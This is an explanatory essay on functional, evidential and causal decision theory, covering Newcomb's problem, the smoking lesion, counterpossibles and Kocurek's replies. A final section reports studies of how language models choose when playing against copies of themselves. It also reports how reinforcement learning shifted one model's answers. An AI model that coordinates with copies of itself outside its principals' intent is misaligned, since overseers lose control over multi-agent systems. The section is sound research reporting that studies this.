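Functional value of a = Σ_s P(s ‖ δ selects a) · V(a, s)

P(s ‖ X) is the probability of the state s after imaging on X, and V(a, s) is the value of doing a in that state. The function δ represents the agent's decision algorithm, which scores every option and selects the one with the highest score.

FDT gives the same numbers as conditioning in Newcomb's problem, but the theories differ in other cases. Kocurek compares their recommendations in three of these. In the *smoking lesion*, some people are born with a lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. In *Death in Damascus*, Death will come tomorrow to the city named in a book written in advance, and you can stay in Damascus or spend a miserable night travelling to Aleppo. *Transparent Newcomb* is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and you can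 see the million.

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | don't smoke | smoke | smoke |
| Death in Damascus | stay | no stable answer | stay |
| Transparent Newcomb | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

Causal decision theory is unstable in Damascus because the more likely you are to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. FDT recommends smoking because a person's decision algorithm doesn't affect whether they were born with the lesion. Defenders of evidential decision theory dispute that theory's entry in the same row, because a smoker can notice the urge before acting on it, as the arsonist could notice his mood.

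The last row is the hardest case for FDT, because an agent following it leaves behind $1,000 even though it can see both that money and the million next to it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this implication. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, reports that Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have constructed variants in which FDT's recommendation looks even worse.

The intervention can target things upstream of the action other than a program's output. *Decision theory*, a 2009 online post by Anna Salamon, compares three things an agent can set: its action, its "innards" (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions), or the output of the algorithm that the circuitry carries out. In Newcomb's problem, setting the innards is enough to justify one-boxing if the predictor scanned them. Setting the innards differs from setting the output when nobody scans anything.

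In one version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, two distant computers run the same program on the same input. Each can give up one point to give the other two points. If both do this, each gains one point, and if neither does, each gets zero. If only one does, it loses one point and the other gains two.

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem, after a scan | Distant copy, no scan |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | both boxes | doesn't pay |
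| Its innards | one box | doesn't pay |
| Its algorithm's output | one box | pays |

The equations for the two actions are A₁ = O and A₂ = O. Setting A₁ doesn't change A₂, so keeping the point is always better by 1. Setting O changes both actions, and then giving up the point is better by 1. The assignment A₁ ≠ A₂ is possible, since a technician could tamper with one of the computers, but it describes a fault in that computer, and the agent is deciding what to do when its hardware works.

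### The need for counterpossibles

Algebraically, do(O = 2) is an ordinary intervention, and its submodel has a solution. But if G in fact returns 1, the equation it replaces is a mathematical truth, and "if G had returned 2" is a counterpossible. In Lewis's theory, every counterpossible is vacuously true, so the theory gives FDT no basis for comparing outputs.

FDT's proponents concede that they lack a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Levinstein and Soares agree that FDT can't succeed without a better theory. Part of the difficulty is knowing which equations to keep. Suppose the predictor ran a simplified program that agrees with G on nearly all inputs, instead of G itself. Would that program also have returned 2 if G had? An experimenter can intervene on lightning to find out whether it affects the fire,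 but can't make G return a different value. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no method exists for discovering such dependencies.

Schwarz raised a further problem in 2018 about the probabilities in the FDT formula. If we suppose that a contradiction, "A and not A", is true, then A and "not A" each seem to have probability 1. But the axioms of probability require those two numbers to add up to 1. An agent that calculates expected values from impossible suppositions may therefore not be using probabilities at all.

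Kocurek answers that FDT usually doesn't need counterpossibles. The phrase "my algorithm" can refer to the function I actually run, or to whichever function I run in the situation under discussion. "The number of planets" is ambiguous in the same way. Eight couldn't have been odd, but the number of planets, which is eight, could have been odd if the solar system had formed differently. Similarly, G couldn't have returned 2, but the algorithm I run could have if I had been running a different one.

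On this reading, the equation for O in the Newcomb model stays in place and G changes. All the equations hold in the resulting assignment, so the supposition is a backtracking counterfactual about an agent built or brought up differently. The winnings are still $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Kocurek thinks this reading also preserves FDT's recommendations in the other standard cases, and that it suits people better, because hardly anyone knows which function represents their decision-making.

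The reply fails for an agent that is certain it would be running the same algorithm whatever that algorithm selected. Kocurek calls this condition *Counterfactual Robustness*. A person might come to meet it after years of therapy or by committing completely to a theory. The obvious candidates are artificial agents that can read their own code, and researchers first developed FDT for such agents. But knowing its own code doesn't seem to be enough for an agent to meet the condition, because a robot can be certain that it runs G and still think it would have been running a different algorithm if it had chosen otherwise.

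Kocurek argues that counterpossibles are manageable for agents that do satisfy the condition. Some philosophers extend Lewis's ordering with logically impossible worlds, and others add nodes much like O to causal models to represent mathematical facts. Kocurek answers Schwarz by separating two meanings of "not". Under an impossible supposition, an agent may use "not" in a deviant way and give probability 1 to the sentence "A and not A". The theorist describing this agent keeps the ordinary "not", and in the theorist's language the agent's probabilities still satisfy the axioms.

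Kocurek's own approach treats an impossible supposition as a shift in what the words mean, so people work out its consequences by considering other interpretations. He admits that the space of interpretations is vast and the theory is incomplete. This incompleteness matters for Newcomb's problem because the agent has to know whether the million would be there before it can choose a box. The rules for reinterpreting "G returns 2" don't obviously determine what a predictor would have done with the money.

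### Doing without impossible programs

Some AI researchers conclude that agents shouldn't reason about impossible outputs at all. On one view, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before it decides, the agent doesn't know what its program will return, so either output is possible as far as it can tell, and it can ask what follows from each. Once it has calculated its output, the question no longer arises.

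This approach needs no impossible assignments, but it makes the evaluation of an action depend on who evaluates it. A faster computer may already have worked out what the agent will do and ruled out one of the options, which makes it hard for the computer and the agent to agree on whether the agent chose well. The five-and-ten problem also returns if the agent reasons with material conditionals. A possible defence is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, rather than as ratios, so that they can have values even for actions of probability zero.

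Another proposal keeps counterfactuals but lets the source code vary. Suppose a robot reads that its code is X and then turns left. If it had turned right after reading the same thing, its code could not have been X, because X turns left on that input. So when the robot considers turning right, it should suppose that its programmers wrote some other code, Y. This applies something like Kocurek's reading of "my algorithm" even to an agent that has seen its code. The proposal also blocks the argument in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can still prove that X takes the $5, but when it supposes that it takes the $10, it no longer assumes that it runs X.

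The drawback is that the supposed world may be very different from the real one. For example, a robot may have faced the same choice many times and learned that turning left earns 10 and turning right earns 5. To evaluate turning right, it has to imagine code that turns right despite this experience, perhaps because of a special exception for the hundredth round. Programmers who write such exceptions may live in unusual worlds, and in some of these, turning right might earn 100. If the robot gives those worlds enough weight, it turns right and earns 5 instead of 10.

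Defenders of the proposal answer that the alternative is stranger, because it asks the robot to imagine that a program which always picks the better option picks the worse one. They seem right about coherence, but their point doesn't help the robot earn 10. A supposition with do() may be incoherent here, but it doesn't change the rewards, which the robot needs to know.

More generally, any justification for a way of evaluating counterfactuals may be circular. The argument that agents should use FDT is that they *would* do better with it than with something else, which is already a counterfactual. Someone who accepts this circularity can regard counterfactual thinking as an evolved habit that we refine using counterfactual thinking itself. A deflationary reply is that counterfactual reasoning is a set of operations on a model of the world, and its results are as good as the model. This explains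 the forest fire well enough, but it gives less guidance in Newcomb's problem, where the parties can agree on every equation and still disagree about which one to replace.

### How language models choose

Language models may soon have to make such choices, since many copies of one model can run and interact. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of test questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test whether a model can identify what evidential and causal decision theory recommend, and others test which recommendation it chooses. In their tests, more capable models tended to choose the evidential answers.

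Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the questions in April 2026 and found the same correlation. According to the extracts in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's system card, Anthropic wanted an indication of how future models might deal with copies of themselves. It left out FDT because the questions require only basic knowledge of decision theory.

This omission makes the trend hard to interpret, because FDT agrees with evidential decision theory on almost all the questions. Yudkowsky suggested looking for models that take one box *and* smoke in the smoking lesion, as FDT recommends. In an informal test in early 2026, several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, did both. But an evidential decision theorist who thinks the urge already reveals the lesion would do both too. Opus 4.7's departures from the evidential answers don't point to FDT either. In one check,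 which excluded questions that also tested other attitudes, Opus 4.7 departed from the evidential answer on 17 questions, and FDT recommends the evidential answer on 13 of them.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested behaviour more directly. They had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always refused to cooperate. With a similarity score, the models behaved very differently from each other:

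| Model | Cooperation as similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from never to always, which it reaches between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | mixes both actions throughout, with a slow rise |

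Each figure comes from only ten answers, so Claude's peak is seven answers out of ten. The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100% similarity, as someone intervening on their own action would. Other models read the score as the probability b that the other player would make the same choice. In the dilemma with the distant copy, paying is then worth 2b − 1. If the model assumes that a player who doesn't copy it will refuse to pay, refusing is worth 0, so paying is better when b is above 1/2. If it assumes that such a player does the opposite, refusing is worth 2 − 2b, so paying is better when b is above 3/4. Kundu and colleagues found the first assumption more often than the second in the models' reasoning.

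They also built a theory of this kind of reasoning. In a *similarity equilibrium*, no player gains by switching strategy if every other player switches in the same way with probability b. At b = 0, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which players treat their choices as independent. At b = 1, identical players must choose the strategy that is best for them when they all choose it.

But the models' choices don't show that they understand the correlation. Cooperation hardly changed when Kundu and colleagues used different benchmarks to calculate the score, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A number labelled "similarity" may simply trigger an association with arguments for cooperation in a model's training data.

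Training can push models in the other direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, describes Kimi K2.6 playing against copies of itself with the payoffs above. RL is *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high scores. If every copy gives up its point with probability p, the average score is 2p − p = p, so the copies do best if they always give it up. But in any single game, a copy scores one more by keeping its point, whatever the other copy does. Training on each copy's own score therefore rewards keeping the point, until all the copies keep it and score 0.

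In a sample of 1,000 answers, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after the training. Oesterheld and colleagues had asked whether training in Newcomb-like situations would affect a model's answers to abstract questions, and for this model it did. The result covers only one model and one type of game, so it doesn't show how general the effect is. But it is a reason to doubt that more capable models will keep moving towards the evidential answers, since developers who train agents together may score each one separately.
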